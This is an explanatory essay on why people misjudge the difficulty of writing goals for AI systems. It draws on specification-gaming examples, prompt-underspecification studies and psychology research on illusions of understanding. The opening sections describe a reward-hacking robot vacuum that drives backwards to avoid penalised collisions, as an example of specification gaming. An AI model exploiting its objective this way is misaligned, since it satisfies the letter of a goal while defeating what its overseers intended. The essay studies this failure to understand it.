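# Illusions of understanding in judging how hard it is to specify AI goals

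## What it takes to write down a goal, and what counts as misjudging it

Goal specification means stating what an AI system should achieve, in code, numbers or words, so that a system that pursues the statement does what its author wants. One programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, so he connected it to a neural network, a program that learns from feedback, and set up the feedback to reward speed and punish collisions of the front bumper. The robot started driving backwards, because it had no bumper at the back and so wasn't punished for collisions there. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, and it also appears in Victoria Krakovna's collection *Specification gaming examples in AI*. This anecdote doesn't show how often such things happen, but it illustrates most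 of the subject's vocabulary.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a CSET brief for policymakers, describes getting the intended behaviour out of a written statement as a key challenge for machine learning research. People may not foresee this challenge, since someone can feel sure of what they want from a machine and still leave out much of it when they write it down. How much this matters is disputed. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom Mitchell quotes, thinks that a highly competent machine combined with people who specify their preferences imperfectly would be enough for catastrophe. Mitchell doubts that anyone could insert goals into an intelligent system so simply.

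The programmer wrote a reward function, a rule that gives a learning agent a number for each situation or action. Training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour collects the largest total over time. He cared about the task metric, his own measure of success, which was presumably something like driving quickly without collisions at the front or back. Suppose the reward function gives one point per metre and subtracts five for each front-bumper hit, while his task metric subtracts five for any hit. The figures below are invented.

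| Way of driving | Metres | Front hits | Rear hits | Reward function | Task metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forwards, fast | 100 | 6 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Forwards, careful | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Backwards, fast | 100 | 0 | 6 | 100 | 70 |

As long as the robot drives forwards, the two scores agree, and a programmer who pictured only forward driving would have no reason to suspect the rule. The owner would choose careful forward driving. Training chooses reverse. (Neither score gives any credit for picking up dirt, incidentally. The programmer was after navigation, so perhaps he didn't mind.)

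A goal of this kind is misspecified, because the behaviour that best satisfies it is not the one its author wanted. A goal is underspecified when several different behaviours satisfy it, some of them unwanted. If the room were so open that a careful robot could also cover 100 metres without a hit, driving forward and driving backward would both earn 100 points, and the rule would give no reason to prefer either. Krakovna calls the robot's trick specification gaming, meaning behaviour that literally satisfies the stated objective while defeating its purpose. She admits that the category is somewhat vague and reserves it for clear hacks rather than solutions that are merely poor.

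*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) defines these errors formally. Take a domain *D* (the environment and what each action does in it), a target behaviour *τ*, and a stated objective *O*. The objective is correctly specified if *τ* is an optimal solution to the problem ⟨*D*, *O*⟩, and misspecified if it isn't. It is underspecified if some other behaviour is also optimal, so a goal can be both correct and underspecified. In the extreme case, a reward function gives zero for everything, which makes every behaviour optimal, including the desired one, and gives the machine no information about what its author wants. The paper also defines overspecification, where a correct and unambiguous statement is longer than it needs to be. Its test for underspecification is stricter than ordinary usage because it counts any second optimal behaviour, even when the difference wouldn't matter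 to most owners, such as whether a robot turns left or right at the sofa.

### What each kind of statement leaves to the machine

Developers now state goals mainly as reward functions, written instructions, or written principles that shape training. A reward function leaves the choice of behaviour entirely to the machine and doesn't convey the purpose behind the numbers, so the score has to include everything the author cares about. Engineers mostly choose the numbers by trial and error, and even specialists make mistakes in them, as Rani and colleagues point out.

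Written instructions rely on common sense. Mitchell remembers an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which inferred what she had intended by a faulty command and was right surprisingly often. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, do something similar on a much larger scale, filling in whatever a developer's prompt omits. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt as underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Its example is a travel adviser whose prompt sets the task and a casual tone and rules out handling transactions, but doesn't mention visas or the weather, so a customer may reach the border without the right papers.

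To find out how well models fill such gaps, Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left different ones out of different prompts, and checked the outputs. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under some condition, such as warning about bad weather. After a model update, compliance was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem, because accuracy fell by as much as 19% as more requirements were added to the prompts. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones guessed better, so the 41.1% is probably out of date. The weakness on conditional requirements seems more likely to last, because people writing prompts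 are least likely to think of testing those cases.

An omission doesn't prove that the author was confused about the goal. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which hired annotators were given a complete instruction and had to convey it through a chat window. They conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. People normally leave things out when they communicate, and they may expect the listener to work out the rest.

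Written principles shape a model during training, before any user has asked for anything. The developer describes how the model should behave in general, and training moves the model towards that description. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, calls its document a constitution. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses these principles during training to critique and revise its own responses. Anthropic wants models that can "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec. It combines hard rules with defaults, which are best guesses for cases where the user or developer has expressed no preference.

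Principles leave the model to judge how to weigh one against another in cases nobody foresaw. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason not to leave too much to that judgement: if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate where the boundaries lie, and the model would make all those decisions. It also concedes that good principles are not enough, because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. The document that sets out the principles therefore also has to allow for failure. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage when the model makes errors.

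### When a mistake is an illusion

The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to think one understands how something works in more detail than one does. People usually notice it when they try to explain the thing, as participants did in the original 2002 experiments by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, which used zippers and other everyday devices.

Overconfidence is broader than the illusion of explanatory depth. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy) divides it into overestimation (a student thinks he got five quiz answers right but got three), overplacement (he wrongly thinks he beat his classmates) and overprecision (he is too sure of his beliefs). The illusion of explanatory depth is a kind of overestimation, and the reason to treat it separately is that it seems stronger for some subjects than others. According to the summary of the original experiments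 in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), people overestimated their grasp of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, are less sure that the illusion is distinct from general overconfidence. They found that trying to explain one phenomenon lowered people's ratings of their understanding of quite different ones, as one would expect if the illusion were general overconfidence in a particular setting. This matters for AI goals because it isn't obvious which kind of knowledge a goal calls for. Knowing what one wants from a clean room looks more like knowing a recipe, while foreseeing what a learning robot will do with a reward for speed looks more like knowing how a zipper works. If the illusion is confined to mechanisms, it should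 affect the second but have little effect on the first.

Lacking the skill to write down a goal is different from misjudging how hard it is. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, describe scientists whose mathematical models of aircraft wings work quite well, but who admit that they don't understand the models well enough to explain them. Other experts replied that the physics is well understood, and Shiffrin and colleagues leave open what the modellers privately believe. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, goes further, asking whether scientists suffer from illusions at all merely because their explanations are always incomplete. Similarly, any statement of what a machine should do will leave something out, and its author may know that.

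A claim of illusion therefore needs three measurements. The first is performance, measured by running the stated goal and counting how often the behaviour is what the author wanted. The other two are the person's own ratings of how well they can do the task, one from before the attempt and one from after it. In another invented example, four people each write a reward function for the vacuum cleaner, and a researcher tries each one in ten furnished rooms. Before writing anything, each person predicts how many rooms will go well, and they predict again after writing but before seeing a result.

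| Person | Prediction before | Rooms that went well | Prediction after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Carla | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Dev | 9 | 9 | 4 |

Ana did as badly as Ben and Carla, but she had no illusion, because she knew she couldn't write a good reward function. Poor performance alone therefore doesn't show how people judge their own ability. Ben had an illusion, and the attempt removed most of it. Carla had the same illusion, but trying didn't change her view, so a study that looked only for a fall in ratings would miss her. Dev's prediction fell as far as Ben's, but his first prediction was right, so a fall alone doesn't show an illusion either.

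Experiments usually ask people to rate their understanding from 1 to 7. No one can say what the correct rating would have been, so a drop after people try to explain something shows that they changed their minds but does not directly show that they had been wrong. Some of the drop also has nothing to do with explaining. When Meyers and colleagues had one group copy out a description of a room instead, that group's ratings fell about half as much as the ratings of those who explained. A study without such a comparison group will overstate the effect of explaining. A feeling of ease is also an unreliable measure of performance. Most participants in a study by Rani and colleagues found it easier to list the facts that should hold at the end of a task than to assign rewards, but they were no more likely to get the list right.

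Showing that someone has underestimated the difficulty, rather than misjudged themselves, requires an average over many people's actual attempts. Moore and Healy write a person's score on a quiz as *X* = *S* + *L*, where *S* is the average score of everyone who takes it, a stand-in for how easy it is, and *L* is the person's own skill or luck. A person can misjudge either part. If the average reward function works in four rooms out of ten, a woman who expects eight for everybody, herself included, has underestimated the difficulty. A man who expects four for other people and eight for himself has judged the difficulty correctly but misjudged his own skill or luck.

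Even a real overestimate may not come from an illusion about one's own understanding. In Moore and Healy's model, a person who has just finished a quiz has a noisy gut feeling *y* about her score, which she combines with the score *m* that she expected beforehand. Her estimate is *αm* + (1 − *α*)*y*, with *α* between 0 and 1. If she expected five, her gut feeling matches her true score of three, and *α* is one half, she will guess four. She overestimates her score by one point even though she reasons properly, because the quiz was harder than she had reason to expect.

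For AI goals, the average also depends on the model. A prompt that leaves out visas can be adequate for a model that mentions them anyway and bad for one that doesn't, so any measure of difficulty has to name the model that will pursue the goal. No published experiment appears to have included all these measurements while people stated goals for an AI system, and the evidence on whether people misjudge the task is mostly indirect.

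## Experiments in which people rate what they understand and then explain it

Much of that indirect evidence comes from a single procedure, which Rozenblit and Keil devised for their 2002 experiments and other psychologists have since reused with small changes. Participants first read examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding and learn to score their own understanding from 1 to 7, so that everyone has roughly the same idea of what a 7 means. Then they rate how well they understand the workings of 48 things, such as can openers and zippers.

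Each participant then writes a step-by-step account of how four of the 48 items work, in which each step must cause the next. According to Gaviria and Corredor, participants next answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation. When Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) repeated the procedure with a hand-operated air pump in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, the question was how pulling the handle gets air into the chamber.

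Participants rate themselves again after each of these steps. In every rating but the last, they score the understanding they had at the outset, which they can compare with the expert's explanation once they have read it. In the final rating, they score what they understand after reading the explanation, so this rating should rise. If it fell too, the earlier drops might only mean that participants rate themselves lower each time they are asked.

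*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) reports that the ratings fell strongly at each step and that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. Rozenblit and Keil also tested other kinds of knowledge, and the contrast was sharpest for procedures, where participants no longer overestimated their understanding. For example, people who thought they could explain how to cook pasta still thought so after explaining it.

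### How large the fall is

Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, tested people's understanding of both devices and procedures. They wanted to know whether power makes the illusion of understanding worse, so in two of their three studies participants first imagined themselves in a powerful or a powerless position. The studies had 607 participants in total. In the first study, 163 people, nearly all university students, rated their understanding of 19 items on a 7-point scale and explained three of them. About half explained devices (a zipper, a sewing machine and a tachometer), and the others explained procedures (tying a tie, driving from Bamberg to Nuremberg and cooking pasta). Five trained student judges scored the written explanations on the same scale.

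| What they explained | Imagined position | First rating | Rating after explaining | Judges' rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Devices | Powerful | 2.61 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| Devices | Powerless | 2.53 | 2.33 | 2.53 |
| Procedures | Powerful | 4.43 | 4.22 | 3.88 |
| Procedures | Powerless | 4.24 | 4.28 | 4.20 |

Ratings for devices fell by half a point in one group and a fifth of a point in the other, while ratings for procedures showed no reliable change. This matches the contrast that Rozenblit and Keil found, but the effect is modest. Before explaining anything, these students rated their understanding of devices such as sewing machines at only about 2.6 out of 7. "Illusion" is a strong word for a drop from 2.6 to 2.1 among people who claimed little understanding to begin with.

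The judges' ratings don't fit easily with the usual interpretation of these experiments, set out in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, that a lower second rating shows the participant has become aware of a lack of understanding. The students who imagined being powerless first rated their understanding of devices at 2.53, and the judges also gave them 2.53. By that measure, these students had no illusion of understanding at the start, but their second ratings were still lower.

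The second study had similar results. After 202 people explained a zipper and a flush toilet, their ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.38 to 3.13, while the judges' scores were slightly above the participants' first ratings. If the judges were right, these people rated themselves about correctly at first and too low after explaining.

People have the opposite problem with procedures. The students who imagined being powerful rated themselves at 4.43, more than half a point above the judges' ratings of their explanations, and writing out the steps didn't reliably change their self-ratings. Körner and colleagues class this as general overconfidence rather than an illusion of explanatory depth, because they define the illusion by the change in a person's own ratings. A person who overrates her understanding of a procedure may explain it without noticing her mistake.

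The judges are only a rough check. They were undergraduates themselves, and they agreed with one another less about devices than about procedures. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis of the first study. And a description is an imperfect measure of ability, since someone could tie a tie perfectly every morning and describe it badly. Still, most experiments of this kind have no better check.

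### Why people overrate themselves

A person asked how a ballpoint pen works may first think of clicking it and writing. That is knowledge of what a pen does, and if she rates her understanding on that basis, she will rate it highly. When she then has to explain how the ink gets onto the paper, she lowers her rating.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that this confusion of function with mechanism accounts for most of the illusion. Rozenblit and Keil had told participants only to rate "how well you feel you understand each one". Silk-Eglit and Kurtz gave that instruction to some of their 83 students and told the others to rate their knowledge of the physical and mechanical workings. Everyone then explained how a zipper and the air pump work. With the more exact instruction, ratings fell by 0.60 standard deviations less, and the illusion disappeared for the air pump. The combined analysis seems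 to count most students twice, once per device, which overstates its certainty, but the effect also appears for each device separately. They concluded that people are largely answering a different question when they rate themselves again after explaining.

Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, disagree that the illusion owes much to a vague questionnaire. They point out that in the standard procedure participants read a detailed mechanistic explanation of a device before they rate anything, so they already know which kind of understanding the researchers mean. Someone who still rates how well she knows what a device does, rather than how it works, has made a real mistake about her own knowledge. This seems a fair reply, although it doesn't explain why a few extra words in the instructions helped so much when the example explanation hadn't.

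Zemla and Corral tested the confusion without asking anyone to explain anything. In their first experiment, 329 students rated how well they understood 41 devices. All the students answered the same question, but one group saw each device whole and the other saw its parts exposed, for example a car with the bonnet up or a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 with whole devices and 4.22 with exposed parts, and ratings were lower with exposed parts for every device except the spray bottle. That gap is more than twice as large as any fall in the table above. But the students who saw the parts may have noticed some they didn't recognise, learned something about their ignorance, and sensibly given lower ratings.

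In the second experiment, 381 students rated the same devices without pictures. For each device, two of the three groups also judged whether an unrelated statement was true or false. One group got statements about function, such as the claim that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. Another got statements about mechanism, such as the false claim that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. The mechanism group's average rating was 4.84, compared with 5.10 for the function group and 5.11 for the group that saw no statements.

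Prompting students to think about mechanism lowered their ratings by about a quarter of a point. Prompting them to think about function had no detectable effect, perhaps because they were already thinking about it. Zemla and Corral warn against relying on the second finding because it is a null result. They also concede that the mechanism statements were harder, so the students may just have felt less clever. Neither experiment measured what the students knew about staplers, so the lower ratings were not necessarily more accurate.

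The confusion may also explain a result in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, where people lost some confidence after explaining how a policy works but not after listing reasons for supporting it.

Confusing what something is for with how it works can't fully explain the illusion, though. Rozenblit and Keil also found it for natural phenomena, and things like earthquakes and tides have no purpose. The illusion was somewhat larger for devices, but the difference just missed statistical significance, and they concluded that the confusion was a small factor. Their conclusion fits the evidence better than that of Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, who tested only a zipper and a pump.

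People may also mistake what they can see for what they know. Someone looking at a bicycle can see much of how it works, and may not notice how little of it she could reproduce from memory. In a study that Zemla and Corral cite, most people, including many experts, couldn't correctly draw or pick out the position of the pedals, chain and frame. Rozenblit and Keil found that participants initially rated their understanding higher for devices with many visible parts and few hidden ones. Such devices also tend to have fewer parts altogether, so perhaps people really do understand them better. But in Zemla and Corral's experiment with photographs, exposing a device's parts made people less confident. Perhaps seeing the parts raises people's confidence only if the parts are familiar, and otherwise lowers it.

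Ylikoski lists three more causes that Keil has proposed. The first is a confusion of levels. Someone explaining a car says that the brakes stop it, feels that he has understood something, and assumes that he also understands the brake lines and pads and their parts. The second is that explanations have no clear end, so it is hard to test yourself on one when you don't know what a finished one looks like. The third is lack of practice. People rarely explain how things work, so they have few past failures to remember. All three are plausible and would help explain why procedures are different, but none has had the kind of direct test that Zemla and Corral gave to function.

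Direct tests have given less support to abstract thinking as an explanation of the illusion. Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla reported in 2010 that thinking abstractly, about why one does something rather than how, enlarges the illusion. They asked people either why or how they drive a car, get dressed or back up a computer, then had them rate their understanding before and after giving an explanation. How far the ratings fell depended on which question people had answered, but the first ratings did not, which is odd if abstract thinking works by inflating people's initial confidence.

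Körner and colleagues measured the same habit of mind with a questionnaire that asks, for example, whether "making a list" is better described as getting organised or as writing things down. Answers were almost unrelated to the fall in ratings, with a correlation of −0.07 in their second study and correlations between −0.04 and 0.04 in the third. They also examined the earlier findings statistically and judged the support weak. The evidence is therefore too weak to rely much on this cause, though it is an appealing explanation for why people with grand aims overlook details.

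Finally, people seem to count knowledge as their own when they only have access to it. Zemla and Corral review experiments in which people thought they understood a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understand it, or when they had access to the internet. Even a useless source can have this effect. In one study, people who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane grew more confident that they could land one safely, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

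### How much of the fall comes from explaining

All these explanations depend on the fall in ratings measuring something about the item explained. If a person discovers a gap in her knowledge of zippers, she should lower her rating for zippers but not for snow. Meyers and colleagues found in three experiments that people also lowered their ratings for items they hadn't explained. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis on the same question, reports that participants did this consistently across six experiments and a reanalysis of older data.

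This result has several possible explanations. The participant may reasonably infer that if she was wrong about zippers, she is probably wrong about snow. She may have become less overconfident in general, a possibility Meyers and colleagues raised. Or she may think she knows as much as before but rate everything more strictly, because struggling to write one explanation gave her a better idea of what a 7 requires. The training at the start is supposed to prevent that, but it may not, because reading an example of a deep explanation is much easier than writing one.

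Copying out a description of a room lowered people's ratings about half as much as explaining did. If the same held for the devices in Körner and colleagues' first study, explaining itself would account for a fall of only a tenth to a quarter of a point. This is only a rough guide, because the two sets of experiments differ in many ways.

However, the students who described how to tie a tie or cook pasta also wrote for a while and then rated themselves a second time, and their ratings barely changed. This suggests that filling in the scale twice isn't enough to lower people's scores. Perhaps ratings for familiar procedures are stable because people remember doing them successfully many times, while a rating for a zipper is closer to a guess, which any pause for thought will lower. If so, the illusion would be real, in that people's first ratings of mechanisms are unreliable, but explaining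 a mechanism would reveal it no better than any other pause for thought.

Explaining one thing can change how people rate their understanding of another, which also complicates the comparison with AI goals. Suppose people rate their ability to write a reward function lower after trying to write one. Their ratings might have dropped just as much after explaining a zipper. To show that people misjudge goals in particular, a researcher would need a second group that rates the same ability before and after explaining a zipper. Asking for forecasts in fixed units would also help, because "nine rooms out of ten" means the same thing before and after the attempt, while a 5 on a scale of understanding may not.

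### Scientists and people with power

Most participants in these experiments were students explaining household objects. Researchers and engineers write the goals for AI systems, and officials increasingly write rules for those systems, so it matters whether expertise or authority protects against the illusion.

Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil think that even scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, and that a model that predicts well makes this worse because they mistake its accuracy for insight. One of their examples is Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He also explained the answer in words, but his reasoning was wrong and would have given incorrect answers to slight variants of the problem. A designer whose reward function works in every room she has tried could similarly be mistaken about why it works.

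Data that look simple can mislead people. Canadian figures from the 1970s showed that French-speaking families had more children than English-speaking ones both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97). In Canada as a whole they had fewer (1.85 against 1.95), because families in Quebec were smaller whatever language they spoke, and 85.3% of the French-speaking families lived there. Someone who asked a machine to find the group with the larger families would get opposite answers depending on whether the instruction mentioned provinces, and she might well not realise that she had to choose.

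Shiffrin and colleagues rely on historical cases and on their own experience that even methodologically sophisticated researchers overrate their grasp of regression, the standard technique for fitting a line to data. They didn't ask any scientists to rate themselves. Ylikoski offers several hypotheses for why scientists would be prone to the illusion. Scientists use the same mental equipment as everyone else. Journals give them detailed instructions for presenting data and methods but not explanations. They often have no expert answer to compare with their own, because they are the experts. They also depend on colleagues in other specialities whose understanding they can't check, so they rely on reputation.

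That last reason seems especially relevant to large AI projects, where the person who states the goal may not be the one who trains the model.

Heck, replying to Shiffrin and colleagues, would limit the word "illusion" to narrower failings, such as ignoring evidence against one's explanation or not realising how limited its scope is. His version has the advantage of being testable. If a scientist writes down in advance where she expects her explanation to hold, others can look for cases within those limits where it fails. Heck recommends making such commitments through preregistration (publishing hypotheses before collecting data) and mathematical models precise enough to be shown wrong. But he reports no measurements either. Gaviria and Corredor do cite studies that found the illusion in expert adults, so expertise evidently doesn't fully protect against it. How much expertise helps someone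 who is writing a reward function is a separate question.

Measurements of how power affects the illusion of understanding have mostly not shown a large effect. In Körner and colleagues' first study, participants imagined either choosing a flatmate for their large apartment or urgently needing a room in an unattractive one. After trying to explain how devices work, those who imagined choosing lowered their ratings of their own understanding more, by 0.51 points compared with 0.20. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded, as planned, people who had admitted to low effort or motivation.

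In the second study, participants assigned to feel powerful imagined selecting applicants for a student consultancy, and those assigned to feel powerless imagined applying to it. The scenario made the first group feel much more powerful than the second (4.65 against 2.32 out of 7) but had no detectable effect on the illusion. The third study dropped the scenarios and measured how much influence 242 adults, with an average age of 45, felt they had in their lives. Their ratings of how well they understood devices fell from 4.22 to 3.82, but the fall was no larger among people who felt powerful.

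Körner and colleagues conclude that power makes people more overconfident in general but has only a small effect on this particular illusion. They also found weak evidence that power and narcissism together increase it, but only in some analyses. A minister with a staff of advisers has much more knowledge within reach than a student who imagines interviewing flatmates. If people do mistake such knowledge for their own, that could matter more than the feeling of power, but none of the three studies tested this.

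### Whether a goal is more like a zipper or a recipe

No one in these experiments was asked to state a goal for a machine, so what the results imply about AI goals depends on whether stating a goal is more like explaining how a zipper works or giving a recipe.

The zipper looks like the better comparison for reward functions. The man with the vacuum cleaner knew what he wanted at the top level and may have mistaken this for an understanding of the lower levels, such as which side of the robot could register a collision. He had no finished example to compare his rule with, because a list of everything that matters has no natural end. Few people have written enough reward functions to remember how earlier ones failed. The rule is also short and completely visible, which might be reassuring, although the driving it rewards does not appear in it. Every cause that Keil proposed has a counterpart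 here. That is suggestive, but counterparts are easy to find, and someone looking for them in recipes could probably find a few.

Written instructions are harder to classify. People often brief babysitters and order taxis, and they generally recognise a good result. Körner and colleagues give similar reasons for the accuracy of people's ratings for procedures: the end state is clear, people have had practice, and they are less likely to confuse what something does with how it works. Zemla and Corral note that explaining how to drive a car is very different from explaining how the inside of a car works. A person who types a request into a chatbot is operating it. Like a driver, she doesn't need to know what happens inside, and with daily use she may become a fairly good judge of what she can get from it.

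But a writer's sense of what counts as a complete instruction comes from people. When a student wrote down how to cook pasta, the judge was human, and a person who has cooked pasta won't object that the instructions don't mention taking it out of the packet. The score therefore reflects what the writer and reader both already knew. A machine may share more or less of that knowledge than the writer assumes, and she can't tell which by rereading her instructions. For example, the travel adviser's prompt omitted visas, but a human assistant would probably have needed no reminder about them. So even if people's ratings are accurate for procedures addressed to people, they may not be accurate for the same procedures addressed to machines.

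Easy access to information could make the problem worse. If people feel that they understand what they can look up online, a person with a chatbot open might feel that she has thought of the visas when she only has a way to find out about them. This is speculation, but an experiment could easily test it by having people rate a planned instruction with and without a chatbot at hand.

Even if stating a goal is like writing a recipe, people may still overrate how well they understand it. The students who imagined being powerful overrated their grasp of procedures by the judges' standard, and writing the procedures out did little to correct them. If the same is true of goals, many people who write prompts may be like Carla, and the standard experiment would miss them.

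A direct test would need three groups. One would write down a goal for an AI system, another would write out a recipe, and the third would explain how a zipper works. Before and after the exercise, all three would forecast how well the system will carry out the goal. Researchers could then subtract the effect that any demanding exercise has on people's confidence. If people overestimate their understanding of goals as they do with zippers, the first group's forecasts should fall further than the others' and end up closer to the results. If the forecasts don't change, researchers would need to compare them with the results to see whether they were accurate from the start.

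## How novices and experts picture the same problem

Anyone forecasting how well a goal will work must rely on their own picture of the task. Psychologists call this picture a problem representation, meaning the features, constraints and principles a person thinks a problem involves. Two people can read the same sentence and form different representations of the problem. The best-known demonstration comes from physics.

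Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Participants sorted the problems into piles by how similarly they would solve them. They had no pencil or paper, so they couldn't solve the problems before sorting them. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, and when they sorted the problems again, they made almost the same piles as before.

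The undergraduates sorted the problems by the objects they mentioned. All eight paired two problems about spinning discs, and seven paired two about blocks on sloping planes. The doctoral students sorted by the law of physics that would solve the problem. Six of them paired two problems that looked unrelated but could both be solved with the conservation of energy. The two groups used 20 different labels for their piles and shared only five of them. The doctoral students spent 45 seconds a problem on the first sorting, compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

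In textbooks, certain objects tend to go with certain laws, so the researchers wrote 20 more problems that mixed up these pairings. Two of the problems differed only in the question at the end. A student who had taken one mechanics course put two problems about forces and two about energy in a pile he called "Always a block of some mass hanging down". A physics professor sorted all but one of the 20 by the law the researchers had in mind. This second test is much weaker evidence than the first because it describes the piles of only four people.

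### What a thin picture leaves out

Chi and colleagues asked eight novices and eight experts, who were graduate students, to circle the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was. The two groups circled mostly the same words, and the novices circled slightly more, so the novices hadn't missed the important ones. The experts got more out of the same words because they inferred things the text didn't state, such as that no outside force was acting.

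In one of the problems, a block of mass *M* falls from a height *h* onto a spring of stiffness *k*, and the question is how far the spring will be compressed at most. An expert thought of energy as soon as she read that the block was dropped. The energy the block loses in falling must equal the energy stored in the spring, so *Mg*(*h* + *d*) = ½*kd*², where *g* is the strength of gravity and *d* is the compression. A novice thought of the forces instead, and set the block's weight (*F* = *Mg*) equal to the force of the spring (*F* = *kd*). That gives *d* = *Mg*/*k*, which is the compression after the block has come to rest and is less than the maximum.

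With a mass of 1 kg, a height of 1 metre, a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and *g* rounded to 10, the novice's method gives 10 centimetres and the expert's gives 56. The novice had read about the height, but his picture of the problem didn't include it. Neither did his formula, so he would also get 10 centimetres if the block fell from the roof.

Novices also knew less about when a principle applies. Two experts and two novices each had three minutes per topic to say everything they could about topics such as inclined planes. The experts made 43 remarks about the conservation of energy, and 19 of these stated conditions for using it, such as that the plane must be smooth. One of the novices' 35 remarks about it stated a condition. People may likewise leave out conditions when they write goals. "Drive fast" is a good rule for a vacuum cleaner under conditions that the programmer didn't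 write down.

In another study from the same laboratory, six graduate students and six undergraduates rated how hard the 20 problems would be to solve. The graduate students' ratings were closer to the researchers' own assessment. The graduate students gave a physical principle as their reason 30% of the time, compared with 9% for the undergraduates, who more often mentioned reasons like never having done a similar problem. So the novices were worse at judging difficulty, but the researchers don't report that they generally judged the problems too easy. Someone who thinks a problem is hard because it is unfamiliar may well overestimate its difficulty.

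Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, credits the original study with firmly establishing the contrast between surface features and principles. But Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, used some of the original problems and got different results. Their longer paper, *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, compared three classes of more than a hundred students each with graduate students. Skill varied widely within each group, and the groups overlapped considerably. "Novice" and "expert" are therefore rough labels, and a year of study doesn't turn every novice into an expert.

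It is also unclear why novices sort problems as they do. The usual interpretation is that they organise their knowledge by surface features such as springs and slopes. Savelsbergh, de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler (2011), in *Choosing the right solution approach*, suggest that novices may know the proper types of problem but picture the one in front of them in too little detail to recognise its type. Similarly, a person setting a goal for an AI may know that machines exploit loopholes and still not notice one in her own instruction. If so, helping her picture the particular case would be more useful than lecturing her on loopholes.

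### Problems that acquire constraints along the way

The physics problems had correct answers, and each card contained all the information needed to find them. Goals for AI systems are seldom like that. In 1983 the psychologist James Voss and two colleagues studied how people approach a problem with no agreed solution. They asked participants to imagine being the head of the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of low crop productivity, and to say how they would increase productivity. The participants were specialists in Soviet affairs, political scientists with other specialities, chemists and undergraduates.

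Both groups of political scientists looked for the historical causes of the low productivity, while the chemists and undergraduates mostly didn't. The chemists were trained scientists with years of experience with hard problems, but they reasoned about this one much like the students. The specialists also divided the problem up differently from the other political scientists, so knowing the country mattered beyond knowing the discipline. Because the problem had no answer key, the researchers could compare how people reasoned but couldn't show whose plan would have raised productivity more.

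Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, explains why such problems look smaller at the start than they turn out to be. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both artificial intelligence and the psychology of problem solving, uses an architect designing a house as his main example. The client gives the architect a number of rooms and a budget, which leave most of the house undecided. When the architect gets to the heating, he remembers that it has to keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is five below zero outside. He knew this all along, but it did not affect the design until he thought about heating.

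This happens because a person can work with only a little information at a time. The rest stays in memory until some feature of the problem calls it up. At any moment the architect is working on a small, well-defined problem, though the job as a whole has no fixed definition. This can go wrong when a later decision undoes an earlier one without his noticing, or when some requirements "simply remain dormant" because nothing brings them to mind.

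Simon also considers a robot that plans its actions using an internal model of its surroundings. The model has to leave out most of the detail, so the robot keeps encountering important things that the model omits, and it can then revise the model. A person writing a goal at her desk also relies on an incomplete model of the machine's surroundings, but she can't check it against them until the machine starts working there.

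In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argue that policy problems "cannot be definitively described", partly because people in a pluralistic society don't agree on what the public good is. Simon saw no sharp boundary between such problems and ordinary ones, and expected computers to handle both by similar methods. Both views imply that a first list of requirements will be incomplete, but they differ over whether more work would eventually complete it. More work might more or less complete the list for a household chore, but some of the requirements missing from a ministry's list are matters of dispute, which people can't settle by remembering more.

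### An evening with a household robot

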